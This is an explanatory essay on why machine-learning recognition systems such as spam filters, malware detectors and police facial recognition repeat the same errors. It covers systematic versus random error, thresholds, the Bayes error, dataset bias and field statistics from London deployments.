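# Why machine-learning recognition systems repeat their errors, and what this means for security

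## What recognition systems do and why some of their errors repeat

A recognition system is a computer program that assigns an input to a category or an identity. Mail providers use them to filter spam, security software uses them to detect malicious files, and police forces use them to compare the faces of passers-by with pictures of wanted people. All of these systems make mistakes, and many of the mistakes recur each time the same message, file or face comes back. This matters for security because a repeated error can burden the same innocent person many times and can also help anyone who discovers it. Researchers disagree about where such errors come from. Some hold that every recognition task has some unavoidable error, some blame the training data or the way models learn, and some expect better models to make few of these errors.

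### Features, scores and thresholds

A classifier is a program that performs recognition, the task of deciding which category or identity an input belongs to. It uses features, which are measurable properties of the input, such as the words in a message, the size of a file, or the pattern of light and dark around the eyes in a photograph. In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts the classifier's parameters (its internal numbers, often many millions of them) until its outputs fit a set of labelled examples. The trained classifier combines the features of an input x into a score, s(x). If s(x) exceeds a threshold T, the system reports a match or raises an alarm.

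Many features are proxies, which stand in for the property that matters because the two usually occur together. Groh (2022) repeats a classic example from object recognition in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*. Cows in training photographs mostly stand on grass and camels on sand, so a model can learn to label a cow on a beach as a camel. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a learned proxy like this, which fails when it no longer occurs together with the property it stands in for.

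A false positive is a match or alarm that the system should not have given, and a false negative is one that it should have given but did not. Raising the threshold T can only remove alarms, so it never increases false positives or reduces false negatives. A single percentage therefore cannot describe the accuracy of a face recognition algorithm, as Patrick Grother, who administers face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explained in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). Testers plot the two kinds of error against each other.

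A face search compares a probe image, the picture being searched for, with a gallery of stored pictures. Each stored picture adds another chance of a false match. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) therefore treats the false positive identification rate (FPIR) as a function of gallery size and similarity threshold. FPIR is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that still return a match. NIST labels a search with the threshold at zero "investigation". Such a search returns the closest candidates, however weak the resemblance, even when the person is not in the gallery.

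### Random and systematic error

Engineers distinguished random from systematic errors long before machine learning. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) explains that, in measurement, random errors vary when someone repeats the measurement, while a systematic error gives the same wrong value every time. It also cites ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard for electronics, under which a systematic error has a definite cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar. In a recognition system, an independent second attempt on the same input would probably not repeat a random error, while a systematic error recurs whenever the system receives the same kind of input.

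Collecting more readings helps correct only random errors. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), which deals with faulty data that software has extracted from scientific papers, describes how an error in one paper stands out because it differs from the values in most of the others. If the software misreads a unit in every paper, the wrong values can become the majority, and then no purely statistical check can distinguish them from correct ones. However, systematic errors are easier to repair once somebody has found them. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) gives the example of a term that a text-reading program always misses because its dictionary lacks the word. Adding the word fixes every such miss, whereas novel misspellings and very rare contexts have no common cause to fix.

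*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) defines the per-input error rate, q(x), as the probability that a training procedure, run on a fresh random sample of data, produces a classifier that is wrong on input x. The ordinary error rate is the average of q(x) over all inputs, so it doesn't show whether errors repeat on the same inputs. For example, a procedure with q(x) = 0.05 on every input and a procedure with q(x) = 1 on one input in twenty and 0 on the rest both average 95% accuracy.

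If t classifiers learn from independent samples and each fails on x with probability q(x), they all fail with probability q(x)^t. For three classifiers, that is about one in 8,000 when q(x) = 0.05, but 86% when q(x) = 0.95. A majority vote of three fails with probability 3q² − 2q³, which is lower than q when q is below one half and higher when q is above it. Voting therefore increases the error rate on the hardest inputs. At q = 0.8, for example, the vote is wrong about 90% of the time. A bound from Cohen and colleagues limits how common such inputs can be. If a procedure's error is at most 4% in at least 99% of training runs, q(x) must be below one half on at least 90% of inputs. The bound does not restrict q(x) on the other 10%.

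The idea is older than modern machine learning. In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee published *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software*, a probabilistic model of program versions that teams write separately for the same job. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) summarizes their theory this way: some inputs are hard for everyone, so the versions fail together even when the teams work separately.

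### An invented example: the gate and the vest

In an invented example, a camera opens the gate of a port for anyone wearing a high-visibility vest, which serves as a proxy for being staff. One day, 8,000 staff and 2,000 outsiders approach the gate. Vests are worn by 95% of the staff and 5% of the outsiders. If a match means "staff", the 400 staff without vests are false negatives and the 100 outsiders with vests are false positives. The system therefore makes 500 errors in 10,000 decisions, or 5%.

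Suppose this 5% error were random, with each attempt on each person failing independently. A majority vote over three tries would be wrong only if at least two tries were wrong, which has probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725. The error would drop to 0.725%, or about 73 people instead of 500. At the actual gate, three tries don't reduce the error, because a docker who left the vest at home is without it on every try. If every training run learns the vest rule, q(x) is 1 for 500 people and 0 for the other 9,500.

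Now every outsider puts on a vest. All 2,000 get in, the same 400 staff are still kept out, and the total error rises to 24%, although the classifier hasn't changed. The earlier 5% error rate was measured on a crowd in which few outsiders wore vests, and an attacker has no reason to preserve that condition. The overall error rate understates the damage, because the share of outsiders who get in has risen from 5% to 100%.

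### How unevenly errors fall in practice

Real systems lie between the two extremes. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) compared 13 neural networks on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection for object recognition. The networks were variants of one design that differed in such things as architecture, random starting values and the order of the training data. Their average accuracy was about 69%. If all photographs had been equally hard and all errors independent, all 13 networks would have been right on fewer than 1% of the photographs, and there would almost certainly have been no photograph that all 13 got wrong. Instead, all 13 were right on 48.2% of the photographs and wrong on 14.3%, or more than 7,000.

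The pattern held for eleven models that the researchers had chosen to be as different as possible. Allowing for one dissenting model, 46.0% of the photographs were "trivial" and 11.5% "impossible". Wrong labels in the collection explained only a small part of this. However, most of the 13 variants learned from the same training photographs, so their agreement does not show what q(x) would be with fresh data. Cohen and colleagues distinguish between errors that come from the sample and errors that come from the internal randomness of training. If a group makes up one in a thousand of the population, a random sample of a thousand people has a 37% chance of including no one from it, and every model that learns from that sample lacks information about the group, whatever its random starting values.

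Some of the error is also random. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) studied retrained copies of one small image network. The copies averaged 94.42% accuracy on the test photographs, and the best exceeded 95%. Most of that spread came from the limited size of the test set, and a simulation in which errors on different photographs are independent reproduced it. Even with this independence between photographs, copy after copy can get the same photograph wrong. In a case study in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026), the scores that retrained runs gave to the same images had correlations of 0.79 to 0.92.

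### Why a deployed system repeats its errors

The simplest reason errors repeat is that a model's parameters usually stay constant after deployment, so the same file gets the same score each time. A new photograph of the same face shifts the features slightly, which can change a decision near the threshold but seldom one far from it.

Chatbots and other generative models can repeat their errors even though they add deliberate randomness to their outputs. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, tested six models that accept images, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini3-Flash. The models had to follow a spiral line and name eight coloured dots in order, three times for each of 300 images. The researchers measured agreement between runs with κ, which is 0 when two runs share no more errors than their accuracies alone would produce and 1 when they are right and wrong on exactly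 the same images. κ ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 41.7% to 74.3% of cases, although eight dots can be ordered in 40,320 ways. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found that a language model answering questions sometimes gave the same wrong answer, in substance, in all of 15 random samples.

A deployed model also learns nothing from a mistake unless someone records it and retrains the model. A docker wrongly shut out at a gate will complain, but an outsider wrongly let through has no reason to report the error. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of live facial recognition in London, also omits this second kind of mistake. It lists true alerts, false alerts and the estimated number of faces at each site, but not the wanted people who passed without an alert, so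 those misses provide no examples for retraining.

Errors also repeat because operators install one model at many sites, and every copy has the same weak spots. In the London log, which covers January to mid-October 2026, every deployment used the same minimum threshold, 0.64, with watchlists of roughly 15,000 to 19,000 people. Someone who resembles a person on the list faces much the same risk of a false match in Ilford as in Croydon. Even checks that look separate can share a component. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* describes a satellite catalogue in which two verification routes imported the same table of constants, so no input could have made them disagree about a status code.

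Finally, the same people and objects come back. The police set up their cameras in North End, Croydon, about 30 times in those months, and many who shop or work there must have walked past repeatedly. Biometrics researchers group people by how recognition systems tend to handle them, in a scheme known as Doddington's zoo. *How Unique Is a Face* (2021) lists the groups: sheep are easy to recognise, goats are hard to recognise, lambs are easy to imitate, and wolves easily imitate others. *The Biometric Menagerie* (2012) found in tests on iris images that membership of the groups depended on the recognition system's settings as well as on the person. Someone who is hard to recognise in one system may therefore be easy to recognise in another, but will remain hard to recognise in the first while its settings stay the same.

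### Small rates at large volume

Even a very low false-alert rate produces a steady number of errors when a system scans millions of faces. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gives the Metropolitan Police's figure of 0.0003% false alerts among more than three million faces, or about ten. The force's later statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, reports 12 false alerts in a year, also among more than three million faces. At a rate of 0.0003%, a network that scanned 100 million faces a year would produce around 300 false alerts.

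At the same rate, scanning 330,000 faces should produce one false alert. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports one false alert from that many faces in a British Transport Police trial, and no correct alerts. So even when the error rate per face is very low, every alert can be wrong if hardly anyone on the watchlist walks by.

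The number of errors is predictable whether they are random or systematic, but systematic errors also let an observer predict whom they will affect. The Metropolitan Police's 2026 log contains 17 confirmed false alerts, including two each, on separate dates, at Harlesden, Harrow on the Hill and Catford. The log doesn't identify the people involved, so these pairs may be the same faces or a coincidence. Of the ten earlier false alerts, eight involved black people, according to the BBC. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. If 40% of the people who walked past were black, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about once in 80 times, and if half were, about once in 18. This calculation assumes the alerts were independent, which they were not if one face set off several of them.

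## The view that some error belongs to every recognition task

Two inputs from different categories can look the same in every respect that a system measures, and no rule can then label both correctly. Statisticians, and many of the people who test face and voice recognition, conclude from this that an operator can choose which errors to accept, and can let the system withhold an answer in doubtful cases, but cannot eliminate error.

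### The lowest achievable error

Suppose a mail filter checks only whether a message contains the word "invoice", and 70% of the messages that do are spam. The best rule labels them all as spam and is wrong about 30% of them. In general, the best rule picks the most probable category for an input with features x, and it errs with probability 1 − max P(category | x), where P(category | x) is the share of inputs with those features that belong to the category. The average of this probability over all inputs, E[1 − max P(category | x)], is the lowest error that any rule using the same features can achieve, because no other choice of category is right more often for any x. Statisticians call it the Bayes error.

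Now take a system that compares two photographs and gives a higher score the more alike the faces are. Suppose that scores for different people follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, and that scores for the same person follow another of equal width whose mean is four standard deviations higher. If both kinds of pair are equally common, the best threshold is halfway between the means, two standard deviations from each. About 2.3% of a normal distribution lies more than two standard deviations above its mean, and the same share lies more than two below. The system therefore matches 2.3% of the different-person pairs, misses 2.3% of the same-person pairs, and has a total error of 2.3%. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other:

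| Threshold, in standard deviations above the different-person mean | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.13% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 15.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 50% |

Official guidance in England and Wales allows for this trade-off. Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become 'commonplace' as police use soars* quotes the College of Policing's advice that forces should maximise the chance of true alerts while keeping false alerts "to an acceptable level".

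The threshold with the fewest errors can be a poor choice when one category is rare. Suppose that one passer-by in 10,000 is on a watchlist and that the scores follow the same two curves. Total error is then lowest with a threshold 4.3 standard deviations above the lower mean. In a crowd of a million, the system would classify 99.993% of people correctly and give only about eight false alerts, but it would miss 62 of the 100 people on the watchlist.

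### When a system should decline to answer

A system can also refer doubtful cases to someone else. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the best rule for doing so. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a refusal carries a penalty of d. If the system answers on input x, its expected penalty is the probability that its best guess is wrong, 1 − max P(category | x). Each input can be treated separately, so the total expected penalty is lowest when the system refuses wherever this probability is greater than d. With two categories, the best guess is never wrong more than half the time, so refusing makes sense only if d is below one half.

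With the two bell curves and d = 0.1, the system should decline when the score lies within about 0.55 standard deviations of the midpoint. It then declines 6.8% of all pairs, and wrong answers drop from 2.3% to 0.54% of all pairs. Roughly three quarters of the declined pairs would have received the right answer, so the system gives up about three right answers for each wrong one it avoids.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the refusal rate. If an operator slightly lowers the maximum tolerated risk of error, t, the system also declines inputs on which it had probability t of being wrong. The error rate then falls by t times the share of newly declined inputs. Adding up these reductions gives the error rate without anyone checking an answer.

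All this assumes that the true probabilities are known. In practice, designers often put estimates into the formula, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* calls the plug-in rule. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when these estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate refusal threshold for each category. This limitation is serious for systematic errors, because a model that has learned a shortcut may assign a high probability to the wrong answer, in which case it will not decline.

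### Searching many records

A face search compares one picture with every stored picture. If each comparison between strangers has a false match rate f, and the comparisons are independent, a search of N pictures for an absent person returns nobody with probability (1 − f)^N. The false positive identification rate is therefore 1 − (1 − f)^N. With a false match rate of one in a million, about 9.5% of searches for absent people return someone when 100,000 faces are stored, and about 63% do when a million are stored.

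The UK's Police National Database holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to a briefing by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology. At a false match rate of one in a million per comparison, a search of the whole database would produce 16 or 17 false matches on average, and almost every search would produce at least one. In practice, the software lists the most similar images and an operator checks them.

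Lookalikes and relatives violate the independence that this calculation assumes. Suppose that one person in 100 has a face that falsely matches one stored face in 10,000, while everyone else never matches a stranger. The average false match rate is still one in a million, and a search still produces 0.1 false matches on average. However, only 1% of searches for absent people now return anyone, instead of 9.5%, and always for the same 1% of people, who get about ten false matches each time. Relatives cause a different problem, because a false match rate measured on randomly paired strangers understates the risk for a man whose brother is on the watchlist.

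### Sheep, goats, lambs and wolves

Errors do concentrate in this way in voice recognition. *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves* (Doddington, Liggett and colleagues, 1998) analysed speakers in the 1998 NIST evaluation and identified inherent differences in how recognisable people are as a major factor in performance. The animal groups of Doddington's zoo, described earlier, come from this paper.

According to a passage from the paper, reproduced in the blog post *doddingtons zoo sheep goat lamb wolf* (2013), lambs, who are easy to imitate, and wolves, who imitate others well, each account for a disproportionate share of the false alarms. The passage also includes a warning that an attacker could find lambs by trial and error, or recruit wolves. *Hunting for wolves in speaker recognition* (2010) proposes using measures of similarity between speakers, such as pitch statistics, to focus research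 on speakers who are hard to tell apart.

A finding about voices may not hold for faces, but researchers can test it the same way, by counting each person's false matches and comparing the counts with what chance would produce. If 1,000 false matches fell at random on 1,000 people, fewer than one person on average would have six or more. Ten such people would be strong evidence of lambs or wolves. The iris tests described earlier complicate this, because people moved between the groups when the system's settings changed.

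Live police deployments are a poor place to run this test. British Transport Police, for example, delete the images behind an alert within 24 hours and all other face images immediately. This protects the privacy of passers-by but makes it hard to find out whether the same innocent person has set off several alerts.

### What the police counts include

The Metropolitan Police's figures for September 2024 to September 2025 are the best-known field results in Britain. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts were true and that they led to 962 arrests. The ten false alerts were 0.5% of all alerts and a tiny share of the faces scanned. Officers did not stop four of the people wrongly flagged and spoke to the other six for under five minutes each, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*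 (2025).

These false-alert rates are very low for a search of many records. If the watchlists then held about 17,000 people, as they did in early 2026, one false alert per 300,000 faces is about one false match per five billion comparisons. Supporters of the technology can fairly say that a strict threshold has made false alerts rare.

The choice of denominator matters most at small deployments. In Cricklewood on 3 August 2026, the cameras scanned about 3,500 faces and gave six alerts, one of them false. The Metropolitan Police record this as a false alert rate of 0.028% of faces scanned, but as a share of alerts it was one in six. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs the second figure, though a passer-by may care more about the first. The force's 2026 log also classes some alerts as true but unconfirmed, such as two of the 13 at Tottenham Court Road on 27 February, so the share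 of true alerts depends partly on how the force classifies unconfirmed ones.

The most important omission is the watchlisted people whom the cameras missed. If the system missed 10% of the watchlisted people who walked past in 2024–25, the 2,067 true alerts would imply about 230 misses. If it missed half, there would have been 2,067 misses. The 99.5% figure would be the same either way. Testers can measure misses only if they know who is in the crowd, as they do in controlled trials such as those of the National Physical Laboratory. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but more misses, and field counts show only the drop in false alerts.

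The railway trial mentioned earlier illustrates the difficulty. *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* (Carter, 2026) reports that British Transport Police scanned more than half a million faces in 18 deployments at London stations between February and July 2026, at a cost of £320,786. The system gave only the one false alert, and no arrests followed. At the Metropolitan Police's 2024–25 rate, half a million faces would have produced more than 300 true alerts.

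False alerts do not explain the difference. During the Metropolitan Police's six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, more than 470,000 people walked past and the system gave one false alert, according to the force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. That is almost the same rate as on the railway, yet the Croydon trial led to 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Statewatch's *England* (2026) notes that the force had not released the full Croydon evaluation, so outsiders could not check the count.

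A spokesperson for British Transport Police told Jaffer, in *Londoners wary of Live Facial Recognition rollout*, that the force had set "a deliberately high threshold" to reduce misidentification. But the force's FAQ gives the threshold as 0.64, which the Metropolitan Police also typically use. The watchlist seems a likelier explanation than the threshold. It included only people of interest to British Transport Police, and only custody images that the force itself held. During the deployments, officers working without the cameras' help arrested four people wanted by other forces, who would not normally have been on the list.

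The system may also have missed wanted people who passed, perhaps because of the light or the camera angles on station concourses. The published counts do not show whether it missed listed people or none passed. The force has since extended the trial to November and into Underground stations, and has promised a full assessment at the end.

### How far overlap explains the errors

The lowest achievable error depends on what the system measures. At the invented port gate, no rule based only on vests can have an error below 5%, but a rule that also uses badges could. Adding a feature may lower the minimum error a great deal and never raises it, because a rule can ignore the feature. If the face system in the earlier example had a second score, equally informative and independent of the first, the means of the combined score would be 5.7 standard deviations apart instead of four, and the error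 would fall from 2.3% to about 0.23%. A second photograph from the same angle would help much less, because its score would depend on mostly the same features.

Testers can reply that a police force has to work with the cameras and custody pictures it has, so the minimum for those is the one that matters. This is reasonable, but nobody knows what that minimum is. Almost no two photographs are identical, so testers can't count how often the same x belongs to different people. They can only measure the error of a particular system, which gives an upper limit on the minimum. The overlapping bell curves show one algorithm's scores, and a better algorithm's scores for the same photographs might overlap less. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology cites a 2023 analysis that found a "substantial improvement" in the accuracy of UK face recognition over earlier years. At least some of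 the earlier error therefore came from the technology rather than from inherent similarity between faces.

The argument is stronger when the picture lacks the information needed to recognise someone. The same briefing lists crowded places, poor images and partly covered faces among the conditions that make live recognition less accurate. Identical twins are the clearest case, because even a sharp photograph may contain little that distinguishes them.

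The overlap between the curves also doesn't show whether the same people are repeatedly matched in error. Like any average, the 2.3% false-match rate in the bell-curve example could be spread evenly over everyone or come from the same people at every visit, and the curves, the threshold and the lowest achievable error would be the same. If half of the variance in the scores comes from stable differences between people, someone the system has wrongly matched once has about an 18% chance of being wrongly matched the next time, nearly eight times the average.

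Doddington's results for speakers suggest that real systems do have such stable differences, but the theory of the lowest achievable error does not predict how large they are. The theory also assumes the features are already chosen, so it cannot explain why training would lead a system to rely on the vest when the badge is visible in the same picture.

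## The view that the errors come from the data

On this view, a model relies on the vest rather than the badge because the vest worked in its training pictures. If every docker in those pictures wears a vest and no outsider does, a rule about vests fits them perfectly. Engineers who hold this view look for the cause of a repeated error in the training data. The data may contain few or no examples of some group, the collection method may have added a marker that reveals the category, or the labels may be wrong.

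### Groups that are missing or rare

If a group makes up a share p of the population and a developer picks n people at random, the sample includes nobody from the group with probability (1 − p)^n. A sample of 10,000 therefore misses a one-in-10,000 group about 37% of the time, and a sample of 50,000 misses it about 0.7% of the time. But the larger sample contains only five members of the group on average, which may still be too few to learn from.

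One missing group of this size affects few people, but a population contains many small groups. If 1,000 such groups make up a tenth of the population, a random sample of 10,000 misses about 368 of them, which together make up 3.7% of the population. A random sample of 50,000 misses about seven, or less than 0.1% of the population. More data therefore soon solves most of the problem if the sampling is random.

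Developers of face recognition typically scrape pictures from the internet, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. They rarely sample at random. One influential early collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild, came from news photographs, and 77.5% of its images showed men. If a group makes up one in 10,000 people but appears in only one in a million online pictures, a random sample of 50,000 of those pictures has about a 95% chance of not including the group. If there are no pictures of the group online, even a larger sample won't include it.

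A face recognition system trained on pictures of only a few members of a group tends to confuse members of that group with each other. The Federation of American Scientists gives the extreme example of a system whose training pictures include only one Black person. It would probably learn to associate dark skin with that person, and would not learn the features that distinguish one Black person from another.

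According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, under-representation in training can shift a whole group's similarity scores. When the threshold is strict, even a small upward shift greatly increases the false match rate. In the earlier bell-curve example, a threshold four standard deviations above the different-person mean gave a false match rate of 0.003%. If one group's scores are one standard deviation higher, its rate at the same threshold is 0.13%, more than 40 times as high.

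### Gender Shades

The best-known evidence for this view is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, that classify a face as male or female. The usual test collections showed mostly light-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Groh reports that the highest error rate was under 1% for light-skinned men and 35% for dark-skinned women.

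An unbalanced test collection can hide a difference like this. If 5% of the people in it are dark-skinned women, a program that is wrong about 35% of them and 1% of everyone else has an overall error rate of 2.7%.

After the study, Microsoft balanced its data and quickly improved its results for Black women, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This supports the data view, although companies seldom change only one thing when they revise a product. Groh describes a cleaner comparison from research on skin disease, in which models trained on pictures of only light or only dark skin were more accurate on skin tones close to those they were trained on.

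### NIST's 2019 study

*Gender Shades* tested programs that classify faces by sex, not programs that recognise individuals, but many people cited it as evidence against face recognition. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka pointed this out in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019) and measured the same kind of effect in face recognition. They tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US mugshots, visa applications, applications for immigration benefits and border crossings.

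False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In the photographs from immigration applications, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. But some algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates on East Asian faces.

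This reversal is hard to explain if East Asian faces are inherently harder to tell apart, because the Chinese algorithms would then have had the same trouble. It would be expected if Chinese developers trained on more East Asian faces, though the study did not test that explanation. Grother said at the time that the study had not explored cause and effect, but that more diverse training data might produce more equitable outcomes (reported in Price, 2019, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*).

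Other findings fit the data view less well. Women consistently had more false positives than men across algorithms and datasets, with no comparable reversal. Training sets with too many men could be the cause, but the Federation of American Scientists mentions experiments in which balanced data did not produce equal performance for men and women.

In mugshots, Grother and colleagues found the lowest false-negative rates among white and African American people, but in lower-quality border photographs the rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. They attributed the difference to image quality, since police take mugshots with a standardised set-up. An operator might reduce these errors with better lighting, without retraining the algorithm.

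### NIST's latest results

Large differences remain in more recent tests. In a June talk, *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) reported that an algorithm from 2023 falsely matched about one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, but only one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35. If comparisons were independent, a search for one of these women among 100 others like her would have a 75% chance of a false match, compared with 0.6% for one of the Polish men.

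NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, covers searches of a gallery of about 350,000 people. In its examples, false alarms were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and 19 times as common for West African women. In another example, the false-alarm rate was at most three times the rate for Eastern European women, so 200-fold differences are not inevitable.

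Part of these differences comes from the gallery, because a person has more chances of a false match when the gallery contains more people who look similar. NIST's gallery contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which accounts for only a small part of the 200-fold difference. It contained fewer than half as many West African women as Eastern European women, so if false matches mostly occur between members of the same group, the 19-fold difference corresponds to about a 50-fold difference per stored person.

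The Federation of American Scientists analysed NIST's results as of March 2025 for one-to-one comparisons. Among the ten best-performing systems, the false positive rate for West Africans was on average about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans. It also examined eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions of their software. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing had reduced the differences in their error rates by region, sex and age over time, while Sensetime's had grown. Developers can evidently reduce these differences, but most keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better data.

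### Markers from the way people collected the data

A collection can include every group and still teach a model the wrong rule. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros took 1,000 pictures from each of twelve well-known image collections and trained a simple classifier to identify which collection a picture came from. The classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. With only pictures of cars, from five collections, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The collectors had different habits. One collection showed cars mostly from the side, and another had many racing cars.

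Even a careful imitation of a collection differs from the original. Groh describes how researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another standard collection, by closely following the original procedures. The tested models' accuracy dropped by 3% to 15% on the new sets, apparently because of subtle differences in the pictures.

Such habits become a serious fault when the source of an example is related to its category. This happens often in computer security, where researchers may have to get harmless and malicious examples from different places. In *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024) had two reviewers examine each of 30 papers from leading security conferences. They found sampling bias in 60% of the papers, and at least partial sampling bias in 90%. They found spurious correlations, the kind that produce shortcuts, in 20%.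 That figure may be too low, because the reviewers often could not judge papers that did not try to explain the model's decisions.

One of their examples is malware on Android phones. Many researchers get their apps from AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million apps. About 80% of its benign apps come from Google Play, while the malicious ones come mainly from Chinese app markets. Arp and colleagues trained detectors on 10,000 benign apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese markets. They then repeated the experiment with 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play instead.

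A detector called Drebin found 96.4% of the Chinese malware but only 84.6% of the malware from Google Play, which it missed more than four times as often. Its overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were benign. Part of the drop in detection may be because malware that gets into Google Play is better disguised. However, the web address play.google.com was among the five features that most strongly indicated a benign app, which suggests that the detector had learned to recognise where apps came from.

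### Wrong labels

Random labelling mistakes do less harm than mistakes that share a cause. Suppose the training data contain 100 similar malicious files, and each has an independent 10% chance of being labelled "benign". About 90 of the labels will be right, and a model that follows the majority will learn the correct answer. But if all the labels come from a scanner that doesn't recognise this family of malware, all 100 will be wrong and the model will learn to classify the whole family as benign. A test with labels from the same scanner would count these errors as correct answers.

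Arp and colleagues found inaccurate labels in 10% of the papers. Reliable labels are often unavailable in security, so researchers use services such as VirusTotal, whose labels are not always consistent. Data preparation can also make a label meaningless. VulDeePecker, a program that looks for vulnerabilities in source code, replaces numbers with generic placeholders before it learns. Some of these numbers are the sizes of buffers, the areas of memory that hold data. Without them, it can be impossible to tell whether the data fit. Safe and vulnerable code may then look identical, which raises the lowest achievable error.

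Face collections contain wrong labels too. If one person appears under two names, a correct match between the two records counts as a false positive. The Federation of American Scientists notes that such labeling errors may be more common in some countries, which would distort NIST's comparisons. It also reports that the chief scientist of a leading face recognition company finds only about a 1.5-fold difference between racial groups in practice.

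Duplicate records are unlikely to explain the largest differences, though. Even if 1,000 records included 100 duplicate pairs, only about one in 5,000 randomly chosen pairs would show the same person twice, far fewer than the one in 72 in Grother's example.

### LeCun and Gebru

In June 2020, a program called PULSE, which generates a sharp face from a blurred one, turned a pixelated picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that machine-learning systems are biased when their data are biased. He argued that the program made everyone look white because it had learned from mostly white faces, and that it would make everyone look African if it were trained on pictures from Senegal.

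Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades* and then co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." She argued that harm also depends on who builds a system, what they build it to do and whom they use it on, and that researchers had explained this many times. LeCun later agreed that bias can also come from a model's features, design, training objective and deployment.

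LeCun and Gebru were partly answering different questions. LeCun was explaining why one program made a particular error, and evidence from the skin-disease models and the Chinese face recognition algorithms supports his explanation. Gebru was discussing the harm that systems do, which better data may not prevent.

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid's use of face recognition illustrates Gebru's point. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Rite Aid used it to look for shoplifters mainly in disproportionately non-white communities, with poor-quality pictures and poorly trained staff. Even if the software had made errors at the same rate for every group, most of the people it wrongly flagged would have lived in those communities.

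### More data from the same source

A larger random sample will include more examples of rare groups, and random labelling mistakes matter less as the sample grows. But if the new data come from the same source, a marker will be as common in each group as before. At the invented port gate, ten times as many pictures from the same camera would show vests on the same shares of staff and outsiders. Some training methods can give extra weight to exceptions to the pattern, but only if the data contain some.

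Balancing the number of examples may not remove a marker either. BUPT-Balancedface, a collection of face pictures, includes equal numbers of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces. The Federation of American Scientists reports that later analysis found the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the pictures.

Another case from Arp and colleagues shows that removing the marker can work better. They studied two systems that identify the author of a piece of source code, using entries from a Google programming contest. Many contestants paste a personal template into every entry, including code that the entry never uses. When the researchers deleted the unused code from the test files, accuracy fell by 48%. When they also deleted it from the training files and retrained the systems, accuracy was only 6% to 7% below its original level. The systems had relied heavily on the templates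 even though the entries contained other useful signs of authorship, and adding more entries from the same contest would have added more templates.

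## The view that the errors come from how models learn

In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. A 1904 commission found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right (89%) when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 (6%) when he could not. Pfungst noticed that questioners grew tense as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it. Hans had learned to respond to these movements instead of doing the sums.

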